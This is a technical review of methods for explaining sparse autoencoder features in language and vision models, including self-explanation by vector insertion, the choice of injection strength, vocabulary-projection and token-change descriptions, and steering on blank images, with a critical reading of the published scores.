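If each independent attempt at an explanation has a 30 per cent chance of passing a test, at least one of six will pass with probability 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88 per cent. Comparing the best of six attempts with a single external label would therefore mostly measure the number of attempts. To avoid this, Pepper and colleagues allowed six candidates for every method, including the existing labels, which they either repeated six times or supplemented with five paraphrases. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the repeated labels had a hit rate of 50.0 per cent and the paraphrased ones 60.4 per cent. The paraphrases added no new information about the feature, so the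 ten-point gain came from rewording the labels and keeping the best version.

The highest score is also partly luck. Suppose six candidate labels each have a true hit rate of 50 per cent, and researchers test each one on ten texts. The best of the six will average about seven hits, or 70 per cent. To avoid this, Pepper and colleagues choose a candidate in one round of scoring, then report its score from a fresh round. They don't do this for coverage, so the extra texts still raise it. A label that produces a hit one time in ten has a 65 per cent chance of at least one hit in ten texts and a 99.8 per cent chance in sixty.

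Equal attempts and fresh scoring make the comparison fair, but the result applies to a procedure that can test candidate explanations against the feature's real activations. Someone who asks the model once, without that check, should expect a worse explanation. Pepper and colleagues also choose the candidate separately for each score, so the detection and generation results they report for a method often come from different explanations, and there may be no single explanation that achieves both.

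## Asking a model what an inserted vector means

The simplest way to get a self-explanation is to insert a vector into a question and let the model answer. This requires no training or activating examples. Two research groups developed the technique in early 2024 for the activations a model computes while reading text, and Kharlapenko and colleagues applied it to SAE features later that year. Much of the difficulty is in choosing how large to make the inserted vector.

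### SelfIE

In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) had a model summarise one of its own activations in place of a passage of text. They first run the model on an ordinary text and copy the residual stream at one token and one layer. They then run it on a prompt in which the user's message consists only of five placeholder tokens and the reply begins "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". At layer 3 of this second run, they replace the activations at all five placeholders with the copied one. The model's completion of the reply serves as a description of the copied activation.

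The copied activation can come from a layer much later than layer 3, since all layers share the residual stream. In Chen and colleagues' tests of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, inserting the activation before about layer 20 generally worked best. Accuracy fell at later layers, possibly because too few layers remained to carry the information from the placeholders to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer.

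They measured accuracy with texts from a text-based game. Each text left an object in a certain state, and the model had to choose between that state and a false one, given only the activation from the object's last mention. It chose correctly 60 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the layer the activation came from. A linear probe trained on 100 examples did about as well, and guessing would give 50 per cent. Smaller models did worse, mainly because they often wrote something other than the two options, as the 7-billion-parameter model did in 27 per cent of cases. When those answers were excluded, the small models were about as accurate as the large one. A model can therefore give a bad explanation because it handles the question badly, even if the activation contains the answer.

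Open-ended descriptions have another problem, which is that the model tends to keep writing. If it describes an activation as "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may have represented only the mountain. To check this, Chen and colleagues compute a relevancy score for each token tᵢ of the description:

score = P(tᵢ | prompt and earlier tokens, with insertion) − P(tᵢ | prompt and earlier tokens, without insertion)

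"Attraction" scores about zero if it is just as likely to follow "a popular tourist" without the activation. The score can be misleadingly low for a word like "Everest", which is likely to follow "Mount" whatever the activation represents.

### Patchscopes

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general version. A researcher runs a source model M on a source prompt S and takes the activation h at token position i and layer ℓ. The researcher then runs a target model M\* on a target prompt T, replacing the activation at position i\* and layer ℓ\* with f(h). The mapping f can leave h unchanged, rescale it, or translate it for a different model.

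The target prompt determines what the researcher learns about h. "The largest city in x", with h in place of x, elicits one fact. A prompt such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?" elicits the token that h corresponds to. A list of names with short descriptions, ending in x, elicits a description. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a prompt of this last kind to follow how Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, processes "Diana, Princess of Wales". The activation at the name's final token produced "Country in the United Kingdom" when taken from layer 1 or 2, the title of the Prince of Wales's wife when taken from layer 5, and a description of Diana herself when taken from layer 6.

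The Patchscopes paper also compares the method with probes on twelve tasks, such as naming a country's currency from an activation at the country's name. Patchscopes was clearly better on six and clearly worse on one. For currencies it was right 51 per cent of the time, against 18 per cent for the probe. But the comparison favours Patchscopes, because its answer counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the first 20 tokens for at least one choice of target layer, while the probe had a single guess. Half the tasks also had fewer than 40 examples, which is very few for training a probe.

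A correct answer doesn't prove that the activation contained it. If h represents France and the model answers "Paris", the later layers may have supplied the capital from the model's general knowledge. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore conclude only that the model can get from h to the answer, not that h stores all of it. General knowledge can also override what h contains, so the model may give an object's usual colour when the source text mentions an unusual one. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) aims to measure and reduce this bias.

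The placeholder can also interfere. If h replaces x at layer 10, the earlier layers have already processed x as an ordinary letter, and later tokens can still attend to those activations. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect this is why descriptions became less accurate when they inserted activations at later layers.

### The procedure for SAE features

For SAE features, Kharlapenko and colleagues insert αv instead of an activation from a text, where v is the decoder direction and α is the injection strength. They ask the model what the word "X" means and supply the start of an answer, which also contains X and ends in an opening quotation mark. They replace the residual stream at each X with αv at layer 2 and let the model continue from the quotation mark. They repeat this with other values of α.

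The table compares this with the two earlier methods.

| | Chen and colleagues | Ghandeharioun and colleagues, for names | Kharlapenko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted vector | Activation from a text | Activation at the end of a name | SAE decoder direction |
| Mapping | None | None | Multiplication by α |
| Target prompt | Asks for a summary | Lists names with descriptions | Asks for a word's meaning |
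| Target layer | 3 | Same as the source | 2 |

The exact layer matters little as long as it is early. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that inserting the vector at the embedding also works, and *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* reports that the first few layers work about equally well. Inserting at the embedding means that no layer processes the original X. A commenter on the post by Kharlapenko and colleagues noticed that explanations at high strengths drifted towards letters of the alphabet, apparently because of the X. The commenter got more consistent explanations by shortening the prompt and replacing X with the token for unreadable text.

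A researcher who inserts a feature's decoder direction has to choose its length, because the feature can be weakly or strongly active, whereas an activation copied from a text already has a length.

### Why the strength decides the answer

At low strengths, Kharlapenko and colleagues got many explanations that contradicted one another. At high strengths, the model tended to define the inserted vector as "a word, phrase, or sequence of words used to refer to something specific", which is true of most nouns. The useful explanations came from intermediate strengths, and the best strength differed from feature to feature.

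Pepper and colleagues give an example from Llama-3.1-8B, using the feature that their trained adapter correctly linked to event listeners in code. Without the adapter, the model's definition of the vector was a small hill or mound of earth at strength 1, a device that detects and reports an event at strength 2, and a formal meeting at strength 3. Only the second comes close, and only 17 per cent of the texts written from it activated the feature. Although they chose this case to make the point, it shows the practical problem. All three answers read like dictionary entries, so someone who saw only one would have no reason to doubt it.

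This sensitivity arises partly because, in models such as Gemma and Llama, each layer rescales the vector to a standard length before processing it. The first layer after the insertion computes the same result from 5v as from 50v, then adds that result to the vector it received. If α is small, what the layers add soon outweighs αv, and little of the feature is left by the time the model answers. If α is large, the additions barely change the vector, so later layers receive something close to pure v instead of the word meanings, already processed by earlier layers, that they normally receive.

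Vectors unlike those of any real word seem especially likely to produce generic definitions. *Mapping the semantic void* describes an earlier experiment in which the open model GPT-J defined "hatred" while the word's embedding was shifted further and further from its normal place. At first the model still wrote "a strong feeling of dislike or hostility". With larger shifts the definition became circular, and then changed to "a person who is not a member of a particular group". Shifts in random directions had the same effect, and even random points far from any word produced fluent definitions, many of them about belonging to a group. According to Barez and colleagues, the main limitation of Patchscopes is that an inserted vector can put the model in a state unlike any that occurred in training, which makes its answers less reliable.

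Jacobi and Niv (2025), in *Superscopes*, found that MLP outputs can also be too small or too large for a model to describe correctly. In one prompt, the MLP output at the word "Wales" produced "Tesla, Car Company" at its original size. When they amplified it, the model wrote "Royalty Title of a Woman", which fitted the prompt. They warn that too much amplification distorts the vector.

### Choosing a strength automatically

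A large dictionary has too many features for anyone to read explanations of each one at dozens of strengths, so Kharlapenko and colleagues looked for signs in the model's internals and predictions that a given strength was working.

Their first measure, self-similarity, tests whether the feature is still present when the model begins its answer. It is the cosine similarity between the feature's direction v and the residual stream h at the last token of the prompt, taken at layer 16, near the end of Gemma 2B:

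self-similarity = (h · v) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)

Low self-similarity suggests that information about the feature didn't reach the answer. But self-similarity keeps rising after the explanations have become generic, so the strength with the highest self-similarity tends to be too large.

The second measure is the entropy of the model's prediction for the first token of the answer:

entropy = −Σ p(t) log p(t)

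where the sum runs over all possible tokens t. Entropy is low when the model strongly favours a few tokens and high when it spreads probability over many. It rises at high strengths, as the answers become generic, and often has a dip at strengths between 30 and 50, where the best explanations tend to be. The lowest value overall, however, is usually at a smaller strength and sometimes at zero, where the model receives nothing from the feature at all. A model can be confident about how to begin a definition without knowing what it is defining.

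Because the two measures tend to fail at opposite ends, Kharlapenko and colleagues rescale them to comparable ranges and combine them with a weight w:

composite = w × self-similarity − (1 − w) × entropy

Suppose that w = 0.5 and that three strengths give the following rescaled values:

| Strength | Self-similarity | Entropy | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 40 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
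| 150 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.05 |

Self-similarity alone would select 150 and entropy alone would select 10, but the composite selects 40. The composite put the best strength among its top three much more often than either measure did alone. It still fails when a curve has a random spike, when self-similarity keeps rising at large strengths, or when entropy peaks at the beginning. Kharlapenko and colleagues didn't tune w much, and they thought that a person, or an algorithm that looks for peaks, could sometimes do better. A simpler approach is to set the inserted vector's length relative to the surrounding activations, as Meng and colleagues later did for their trained verbalizer.

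Kharlapenko and colleagues also use the highest self-similarity across all strengths to identify features that the method can't explain. This catches many failures but is sometimes wrong. Self-similarity was low for a feature they describe as a reference from "the first" to "the second", although the model's explanation captured some of its meaning, and high for one they label "Sara"/"trace", which the model failed to explain. They suggest that a value above roughly 0.01 generally indicates success, though the right threshold differs between layers. That is a low bar, since two random directions in Gemma 2B's 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude.

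### A meaning without the word

Even when a vector is inserted at a good strength, the model's explanation may give a word's meaning without identifying which word activates the feature. One Gemma 2B feature is most active on the word "compile" and weakly active on some of its synonyms. The external label correctly identified "compile", while the self-explanations gave its broader meaning. Someone predicting the feature's activity from the self-explanations would expect similar activations on many related words.

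The problem is worse for features that have no meaning to define. One such feature is active on words that begin with "Char". When asked for its meaning, the model sometimes wrote about a gift, as if the word were "charity", and sometimes about something beautiful or charming. These answers make sense if you already know about "Char", but it would be almost impossible to infer the spelling from them. This is partly due to the question, which presents X as a word with a meaning.

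Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore tried a second prompt, which asks the model to repeat "X" four times exactly as written. The answer already contains three numbered copies of X, each replaced by the feature's vector, and the model fills in the fourth. This worked to some extent for "Char", and the measures for choosing a strength also work with this prompt. When it fails, the model usually writes a blank or the word "repeat", which makes failures easier to spot. But self-similarity tends to follow a similar curve with both prompts, so a feature whose information doesn't reach the answer with one is unlikely to do better with the other.

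The reader who replaced the X also tried adding activating examples to the prompt. They took five to ten sentences from Neuronpedia, replaced each activating word with the placeholder, and inserted the feature's vector there. The model then named "compile" at every strength from 10 to 100. But the sentences provide strong clues, since "compile" is a natural guess for the missing word in a sentence about web beacons that gather information. The reader didn't report running the same prompt without the vector, which would be needed to find out how much the vector contributed.

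Kharlapenko and colleagues also show examples of the method's explanations for more abstract features, which respond to repeated words, pairs of names and opposites. The same reader had trouble reproducing several of these explanations, and got references to the People's Republic of China for the "opposites" feature, but may have used the wrong version of the model.

### How the explanations compared with existing labels

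Kharlapenko and colleagues compared their method with Neuronpedia's labels on half of the features in an SAE from layer 6 of Gemma 2B. They generated 32 explanations for each feature, at strengths from 0 to 200, and removed those with low maximum self-similarity. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then judged whether the self-explanations agreed with Neuronpedia's label. It found agreement for about 51 per cent of features when it received all 32 explanations, and about 54 per cent when it received only the three the composite ranked highest.

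This small rise is odd, because the three explanations were among the 32. If the judge had accepted a feature whenever any explanation matched, removing 29 of them could not have increased agreement. Perhaps the many poor explanations caused the judge to miss a match.

The researchers then randomly sampled 100 of the features for which the judge had found disagreement with all 32 explanations, and decided for themselves which explanations were correct. They did this twice, once leniently and once strictly, because it was unclear how to treat cases like "compile", where the self-explanation gives the right meaning but not the word.

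| Verdict | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Only the self-explanation correct | 33 | 20 |
| Only the Neuronpedia label correct | 9 | 21 |
| Both correct | 30 | 29 |
| Both correct, but the right self-explanation not in the top three | 5 | 10 |
| Neither correct | 15 | 15 |
| Feature hard to interpret | 8 | 5 |

On the lenient count, self-explanation was correct for 68 features and Neuronpedia for 44. On the strict count, the totals were 59 and 60. A user who relied on the composite to choose what to read would miss the cases where the right self-explanation was outside the top three, and excluding those lowers the strict count for self-explanation to 49, against 60 for Neuronpedia. Kharlapenko and colleagues conclude that self-explanation may be at least as accurate as the existing labels, but this depends heavily on whether a definition counts as correct when it misses the word.

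The counts are also less precise than they look. The two standards were meant to differ in how they treated self-explanations, so the total for Neuronpedia's labels should have stayed about the same, but it rose from 44 to 60. This suggests that the researchers also judged the labels differently the second time. They based their verdicts on a sample of texts at different levels of activation and, in reply to a comment, called their judgement a "potentially very inaccurate" stand-in for the truth.

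The 100 features also cannot show how accurate either method is in general, because they all came from the roughly half on which the judge found that the two explanations disagreed. When the explanations agree, neither method gains an advantage, because both are right or both are wrong. If the judge was right about which explanations agreed, the 24-point lead under lenient scoring would shrink to about 12 points across all the features tested, and strict scoring would still give a tie. But the judge was far from perfect. The researchers considered both explanations correct for 35 to 39 of the 100 features it had marked as disagreements.

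The baseline was also weak. GPT-3.5 had written the Neuronpedia labels after seeing only a few of the examples that activated each feature most strongly, which tends to produce narrow labels. Self-explanation also had 32 attempts at each feature, while Neuronpedia had one. The comparison shows that a small model can explain many of its own features about as well as a basic external method did at the time, but not that self-explanation would match a stronger explainer given better-chosen examples.

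### A baseline for later methods

Researchers who train models or adapters to explain features now use this untrained method as a baseline. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* applied it to Llama-3.1-8B at five strengths and kept the best explanation. A judge model rated the explanations' similarity to existing labels at 40 out of 100 on average, compared with about 76 for the trained version. Copying the label of the most similar feature in the training set scored 59. At predicting where the feature is active, the untrained method did slightly better than copying, at 36 against 34, while the existing labels scored 43. Some of its explanations therefore seem to have been useful even though they didn't resemble the labels.

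Pepper and colleagues compared the untrained method with existing labels by generation scoring, allowing six candidates on each side. The hit rates were:

| Model and SAE | Untrained self-explanation | Existing labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Llama Scope | 30.1% | 36.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Goodfire | 36.4% | 50.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Goodfire | 48.1% | 50.0% |

Despite the near tie in the largest model, the existing external labels did better on detection scoring, with an F1 of 0.67 against 0.54 for the untrained method. They did better in all of these comparisons.

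## Steering a model and describing what it produces

With steering, a person or a second model describes how amplifying a feature changes the model's output. The steered model doesn't have to define the feature, so this could also work for features with no meaning to define, such as the one for words beginning with "Char". For language models, the versions that need the least compute list the tokens that the feature makes more likely, without generating any text.

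### Tokens that a feature promotes

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested two ways of making such a list. VocabProj, short for vocabulary projection, uses only the model's weights. It treats the feature's decoder direction v as if it were the residual stream after the last layer:

w = W_U LayerNorm(v)

Here LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and w contains a score for every token in the vocabulary. GPT-4o mini receives the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest, and describes what they have in common.

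TokenChange runs the model on 32 random snippets of 32 tokens each and records the score of every possible next token at every position. It then clamps the feature to a high value, runs the same snippets again, and averages the change in each token's score over all 1,024 positions. The tokens are ranked by this average change, and GPT-4o mini writes the feature's description from the top 20 and bottom 20.

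Suppose clamping a feature raises the score of "week" from 2 to 5 at one position and from 1 to 2 at another, while the score of "the" rises from 8 to 8.5 and from 7 to 7.5. The average changes are 2 and 0.5, so "week" ranks higher, although "the" is still the more probable next word at both positions. TokenChange can therefore detect an effect that is too weak to show in a short steered text.

VocabProj ignores what the layers between the feature and the output do with the vector, whereas TokenChange includes it. This matters most for features in early layers, where VocabProj did worst at describing effects on the output. The two methods often produce similar descriptions, though. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, a blog version of the paper, discusses a Gemma 2 feature that is active on "Inauguration", "Election", "Race", "funeral"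 and "opening". Its promoted tokens include "week", "weekend", "day", "month" and "year". The VocabProj description was about units of time and suggested scheduling or planning events. The TokenChange description was about weeks and weekends, with some irrelevant material about programming templates. Neither description names the kinds of event that activate the feature. A reader who also sees the activating words can guess that the feature helps to produce phrases such as "election year".

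Both methods depend on the vocabulary, so they work poorly for features that are hard to express in words, such as one that tracks a token's position in the text. The researchers also didn't separate promoted concepts from suppressed ones, so a description that mentions time could belong to a feature that makes words about time less likely.

### How the descriptions scored

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran their two pass-or-fail tests on every description, one for what activates the feature and one for its effect on the output. Guessing would pass the output test 33 per cent of the time. The descriptions based on activating examples came from Neuronpedia. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed each test (input / output).

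| Evidence | Gemma 2 2B, residual stream | Gemma 2 2B, MLP | Llama-3.1-8B, residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activating examples | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 |
| All three, evidence pooled | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 |
| All three, descriptions joined | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 |

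Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that, across all their models, activating examples do better on inputs and promoted tokens do better on outputs. The output result doesn't hold in Llama's residual stream, where activating examples did as well as TokenChange and clearly better than VocabProj. In GPT-2 small's residual stream, all three scored within about a point of one another on outputs.

The absolute scores are hard to compare between columns. No single method scored far above chance on the output test for MLP features, possibly because each MLP changes the residual stream only gradually. The input scores for Llama may be low partly because a description fails the test when its feature stays inactive on all ten sentences, since both averages are then zero.

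Combining the methods helps more consistently. For Gemma 2's residual stream, descriptions written from both token lists passed 53.1 per cent of the input tests and 63.0 per cent of the output tests. Pooling the lists with activating examples beat the examples alone by 10 points on the input test and almost 16 on the output test, so the promoted tokens also helped to identify what triggers a feature. The examples alone were a modest baseline, since the explainer model saw only about five of the strongest. For neurons in an instruction-tuned Llama model, the researchers also compared the pooled evidence with a stronger external method, which writes several descriptions and keeps the best. The external method scored higher on inputs (89.8 per cent against 86.2) but lower on outputs (39.0 against 41.8).

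Joining the three finished descriptions end to end gave the best output scores in all three columns. This result may be less impressive than it looks, because only one part of the joined text has to match for the judge. Pooling the evidence avoids this problem and did nearly as well in Gemma 2.

The steered texts help explain why the output test is noisy. The researchers clamp each feature to two positive and two negative values, so half the texts come from pushing the model away from the concept. For a feature described as urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions, the positive values produced texts about an opioid crisis, flies in a restaurant and worms in a barn. The negative values produced texts about other topics, including film releases and software. A judge has to match the description to the texts from the positive values and ignore the rest.

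The pattern was similar when six graduate students directly judged descriptions of 100 Gemma 2 features. They preferred activating examples for inputs, VocabProj for outputs, and the pooled version for both. VocabProj's lead on outputs was smaller than in the automated test. The students may have found the subtle changes in steered text hard to see, since the judge model was better than people at matching descriptions to texts.

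### Whether the two sides describe the same thing

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared, by hand, the wording of the descriptions that activating examples and VocabProj produced for 100 features, using descriptions that had passed both tests. For 41 features, the two descriptions were much the same. For 23, the promoted tokens pointed to a broader concept, and for another 23, the descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together, such as events and units of time. For the remaining 13, the descriptions had no clear connection.

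Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found even less overlap in *From Input to Output*. They built an agent that writes three explanations for each feature: what activates it, what it promotes, and how the two are related. Their example is a feature that activates on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely". Among features with reliable descriptions of both input and output, 70.7 per cent had different meanings on the two sides.

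Liu and colleagues also tested how well a description accounts for the measured changes in token scores. A judge model marks the tokens that fit the description. The description's score is the share of the total increase in token scores that falls on the marked tokens, minus a penalty for marked tokens whose scores went down. On 100 features from Gemma 2 2B, TokenChange averaged 27.8 per cent and the agent averaged 66.7 per cent.

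The comparison favors the agent, which can revise its description for up to ten rounds using this same score as feedback, while TokenChange has one attempt. The agent also used about 758,000 language-model tokens per feature, over 150 times as many as TokenChange's 4,840. Still, a single description of a token list accounts for little of the change, which suggests that much of the information in the intervention data is missing from the first description.

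### What the computing costs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimated how many arithmetic operations each method would need to explain every MLP neuron in Gemma 2 2B, not counting those used by the explainer model. Collecting activating examples from 25,000 sequences of 128 tokens would take about 3.9 × 10¹⁶ operations. VocabProj would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴, about 140 times fewer, and TokenChange would take 9.9 × 10¹³, about 390 times fewer.

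The published estimate for TokenChange is enough for about eight clamped runs, which looks far too low for a whole model. One pass over the 3.2 million tokens collects examples for all the neurons at once, but each neuron needs its own clamped run over 1,024 tokens. Clamped runs for about 3,100 neurons process as much text as the corpus pass, and Gemma 2 2B has more than 200,000 MLP neurons.

VocabProj doesn't have this problem because it needs only one small matrix multiplication per feature, so getting a rough description of a whole dictionary takes little compute. TokenChange makes more sense for a few features that someone already cares about, where scanning a corpus would be wasteful.

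Both methods can also describe features that seem dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the resulting tokens and descriptions to write prompts for 1,850 such features. The prompts activated 62 per cent of those in the residual stream but only 9 per cent of those in the MLPs. One of the activated features had a VocabProj description about games and players. A prompt about "player agency" and branching narratives activated it, and when the researchers amplified it, the model wrote about balancing a game and a night of bowling.

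That feature is an unusually clear case. Only 12 per cent of the revived features responded to a sentence written from a description, while 73 per cent responded to a single listed token placed at the start of a text. The researchers also tried up to 1,600 prompts per feature. We can't say how much the lists helped without knowing how often randomly chosen tokens succeed.

### Amplifying a feature on a blank image

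The closest direct comparison of steering and activating examples comes from models that process images. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, studied features in image encoders, which divide an image into patches and turn each patch into a vector. An encoder can't write text, but in a vision-language model, a language model receives these vectors together with a text prompt. The language model has learned to describe images from the vectors.

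The researchers give the encoder a plain white image. In one layer, they add the feature's decoder direction v, multiplied by the injection strength α, to the residual stream at every position j:

h_j becomes h_j + αv

They then prompt the language model to describe the "highlighted" element of the image in one sentence. Since the image contains almost no information, the description should come mainly from the feature. Black images and random noise gave similar results. They chose the strength α on a separate set of 500 features, whereas Kharlapenko and colleagues tried many strengths for each feature.

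For comparison, the same language model describes the five images that activate the feature most. The researchers mark the active patches either with masks, which hide all the other patches, or with heatmaps, which leave the whole image visible and colour the active patches green. They also test a hybrid that gives the model these five images and adds αv to the encoder as it processes them. All the methods use the same language model and similar prompts, so differences in the results should come from the evidence and not from the model's ability to explain it.

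Ferrando and colleagues ran this test on Gemma 3 27B, whose encoder has 400 million parameters, and InternVL3-14B, whose encoder has 300 million. They trained an SAE with 8,192 features on a middle layer of each encoder, using photographs from ImageNet.

### Four ways of scoring a visual explanation

The intersection over union (IoU) measures whether an explanation picks out the right part of an image. A segmentation model marks the area that fits the explanation, and the researchers compare this area A with the patches B where the feature is active:

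IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If A covers 50 patches, B covers 30 and they share 20, the union has 60 patches and the IoU is 0.33. The CLIP score is the cosine similarity between the explanation and the active parts of the images, computed with CLIP, a model that places images and texts in the same vector space. Both scores use the top images from a test set that the explainer hasn't seen.

The other two scores resemble generation scoring for text. An image generator draws pictures from the explanation, and the synthetic activation score is the feature's average activation on them. The AUROC is the probability that one of these pictures activates the feature more strongly than a random photograph from the test set, so an uninformative explanation should score about 0.5.

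The table gives the results for the middle layers.

| Model and method | IoU | AUROC | Synthetic activation | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, steering | 0.211 | 0.675 | 0.324 | 0.186 |
| Gemma 3, top images with masks | 0.211 | 0.723 | 0.330 | 0.190 |
| Gemma 3, top images with heatmaps | 0.198 | 0.791 | 0.364 | 0.187 |
| Gemma 3, hybrid with masks | 0.216 | 0.788 | 0.461 | 0.193 |
| Gemma 3, hybrid with heatmaps | 0.203 | 0.838 | 0.505 | 0.189 |
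| InternVL3, steering | 0.220 | 0.655 | 0.141 | 0.191 |
| InternVL3, top images with masks | 0.224 | 0.768 | 0.187 | 0.199 |
| InternVL3, top images with heatmaps | 0.201 | 0.775 | 0.183 | 0.187 |
| InternVL3, hybrid with masks | 0.228 | 0.823 | 0.254 | 0.199 |
| InternVL3, hybrid with heatmaps | 0.203 | 0.833 | 0.252 | 0.191 |

Steering alone roughly matched top images on IoU, but its AUROC was 0.05 to 0.12 lower. It came closer in an SAE from a later layer of Gemma 3's encoder, with an AUROC of 0.773 against 0.782 for masked top images and 0.857 for heatmaps. It also had the highest IoU of any method in that layer, at 0.204. Its explanations improved with larger language models.

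All four scores test which images or parts of images activate the feature, not whether the explanation predicts how the feature changes the language model's descriptions, which is the evidence that steering uses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' results suggest that steering would look worse on such activation-based tests. Some features may also be active on a concept without producing it. When *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) steered an image generator with a "diagonal composition" feature, the pictures had no consistent diagonals.

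Average scores also don't show how often steering gives the best explanation. Ferrando and colleagues ranked the three methods on each score and kept the explanation with the best total rank for each feature. They then dropped features whose best explanation still scored poorly, which left about 5,000 of the 7,690 active features in Gemma 3's middle layer. The hybrid most often gave the best explanation, followed by steering and top images, which were about equal. Steering was particularly useful for textures and repeating patterns. Its explanation of one feature was a blurred background that gives a sense of depth. An explainer shown five photographs with blurred backgrounds might easily describe whatever is in focus instead.

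### Random vectors and an imaginary bird

Ferrando and colleagues also checked how much the explanations depended on the feature. For 1,000 features in Gemma 3, they repeated the steering test with random vectors of the same length and with directions of other randomly chosen features. They then scored the resulting explanations against the original feature.

| Inserted vector | IoU | AUROC | Synthetic activation | CLIP |
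|---|---|---|---|---|
| The feature's own direction | 0.204 | 0.691 | 0.353 | 0.186 |
| Random vector | 0.149 | 0.439 | 0.008 | 0.179 |
| Another feature's direction | 0.138 | 0.448 | 0.008 | 0.161 |

With the wrong vector, synthetic activation drops almost to zero and AUROC falls below 0.5. The explanations must therefore contain information about the particular feature that the prompt alone can't supply. They may still be imprecise, since an explanation as broad as "animal" would also beat a random one for a feature that responds to dogs.

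The controls also help interpret the other scores. A random vector still gets a CLIP score of 0.179, only 0.007 below the real feature, so the CLIP differences between methods are very small in practice. IoU falls by about a quarter with a random vector. AUROC and synthetic activation separate real explanations from random ones much better, and on both scores steering does worst and the hybrid does best.

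The researchers also tried the prompt with a white image and no injected vector. The 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 correctly described a blank white space. The 27-billion-parameter version, which wrote the explanations in the main tests, described a stylised bird in flight. If the injection is too weak for some feature, the model might invent something similar, and a reader couldn't tell from the description alone. Comparing each steered description with the unsteered one would at least catch inventions that appear in both.

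### When steering and top images agree

Agreement between steering explanations and top-image explanations can help identify good labels. Ferrando and colleagues measured how similar the two explanations were for each feature, using a model that compares the meaning of sentences. When they kept only features above a similarity threshold, the top-image explanations scored better, and raising the threshold improved the scores further. This held in both models they studied, except for Gemma 3's CLIP score.

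The two methods tend to fail for different reasons. Top images can share an object unrelated to the feature, but a white image contains no such object. Steering can make the language model invent something, but it would rarely invent something that is also in the top images. When both methods produce "spiral staircase", the feature is the most likely cause of both results.

Part of the effect may come from which features pass the filter. Features for common, concrete objects are easy to explain with either method, and an image generator can also draw those objects well. Agreement would then predict high scores even if steering added no information about whether a particular label is right. One way to test this would be to check whether agreement with steering predicts quality better than agreement between two explanations from different sets of top images does. The two methods also share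 a language model, so they could produce some of the same mistakes.

### Adding the feature to its own top images

The hybrid combines steering with real examples shown to the explainer. It improved AUROC over top images by 0.047 to 0.065 in Gemma 3's middle layer, and by about the same in InternVL3. The Gemma 3 gain is no larger than the gain from replacing masks with heatmaps, which raised the AUROC of top images by 0.068 without any steering.

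Ferrando and colleagues report that the hybrid was best on every score across models and layers, but in their later-layer results, steering alone had the highest IoU and top images with heatmaps had a slightly higher CLIP score than the hybrid with heatmaps. The hybrid's gains in AUROC and synthetic activation are consistent and don't depend on finding better images. Ordinary top-image explanations improved more and more slowly as the researchers enlarged the collection from which they drew the top five, particularly beyond 15,000 images. Adding the feature improved the explanations further than enlarging the collection had.

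The random-vector controls cover only steering on a white image, so they don't show how much of the hybrid's gain depends on inserting the correct direction. The correct direction probably matters a good deal, given how badly random vectors did on their own, but repeating the hybrid with a random vector would show how much.

By the researchers' formula, the hybrid takes about as much computation as top images, while steering alone takes about a fifth as much to write an explanation, because the model processes one image instead of five. Steering also avoids the search for top images. The formula overstates that saving because it assumes the search runs the whole model, but finding images that activate an encoder feature requires only the much smaller encoder. As with text, one search also serves all the features.

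A hybrid explanation can consist of images instead of a sentence. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) tests a version that shows the images that most activate a feature (the top images) next to reconstructions of them with the feature amplified and suppressed. Another model, GPT-5.6-Terra, uses these pictures to predict which of two new images activates the feature more. The benchmark covers 1,000 features with five image pairs each, and compares this version with top images alone and with top images next to ones that barely activate the feature. Pictures avoid the need to describe a visual pattern in words, but the person or model using them still has to work out what changed.

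### Background features described as animals

In Ferrando and colleagues' example, a feature's top images led to the explanation "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". Steering the same feature on a white image led to a description of a dense cluster of branches with small, dark berries, and the hybrid method gave "Flowering tree branch". Photographs of small birds often include branches, so a feature that responds to branches can have top images full of birds. The researchers call this contextual bias.

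The researchers took the 300 features with the largest difference in IoU between steering and top images. Gemma 3 27B sorted their explanations into background, animal or other, and the researchers counted how many changed from "background" to "animal" under each method.

| Model and marking | Steering | Top images | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, masks | 0 | 23 | 12 |
| Gemma 3, heatmaps | 0 | 125 | 116 |
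| InternVL3, masks | 0 | 19 | 13 |
| InternVL3, heatmaps | 0 | 125 | 117 |

Steering's zeros probably follow from how the count is defined. For each method, the count appears to be the number of features that the method described as animals and steering described as background. Steering can't give the same feature both descriptions, so it would score zero even if many of its explanations were wrong. The table also has no column for the opposite error, in which steering describes an animal feature as background.

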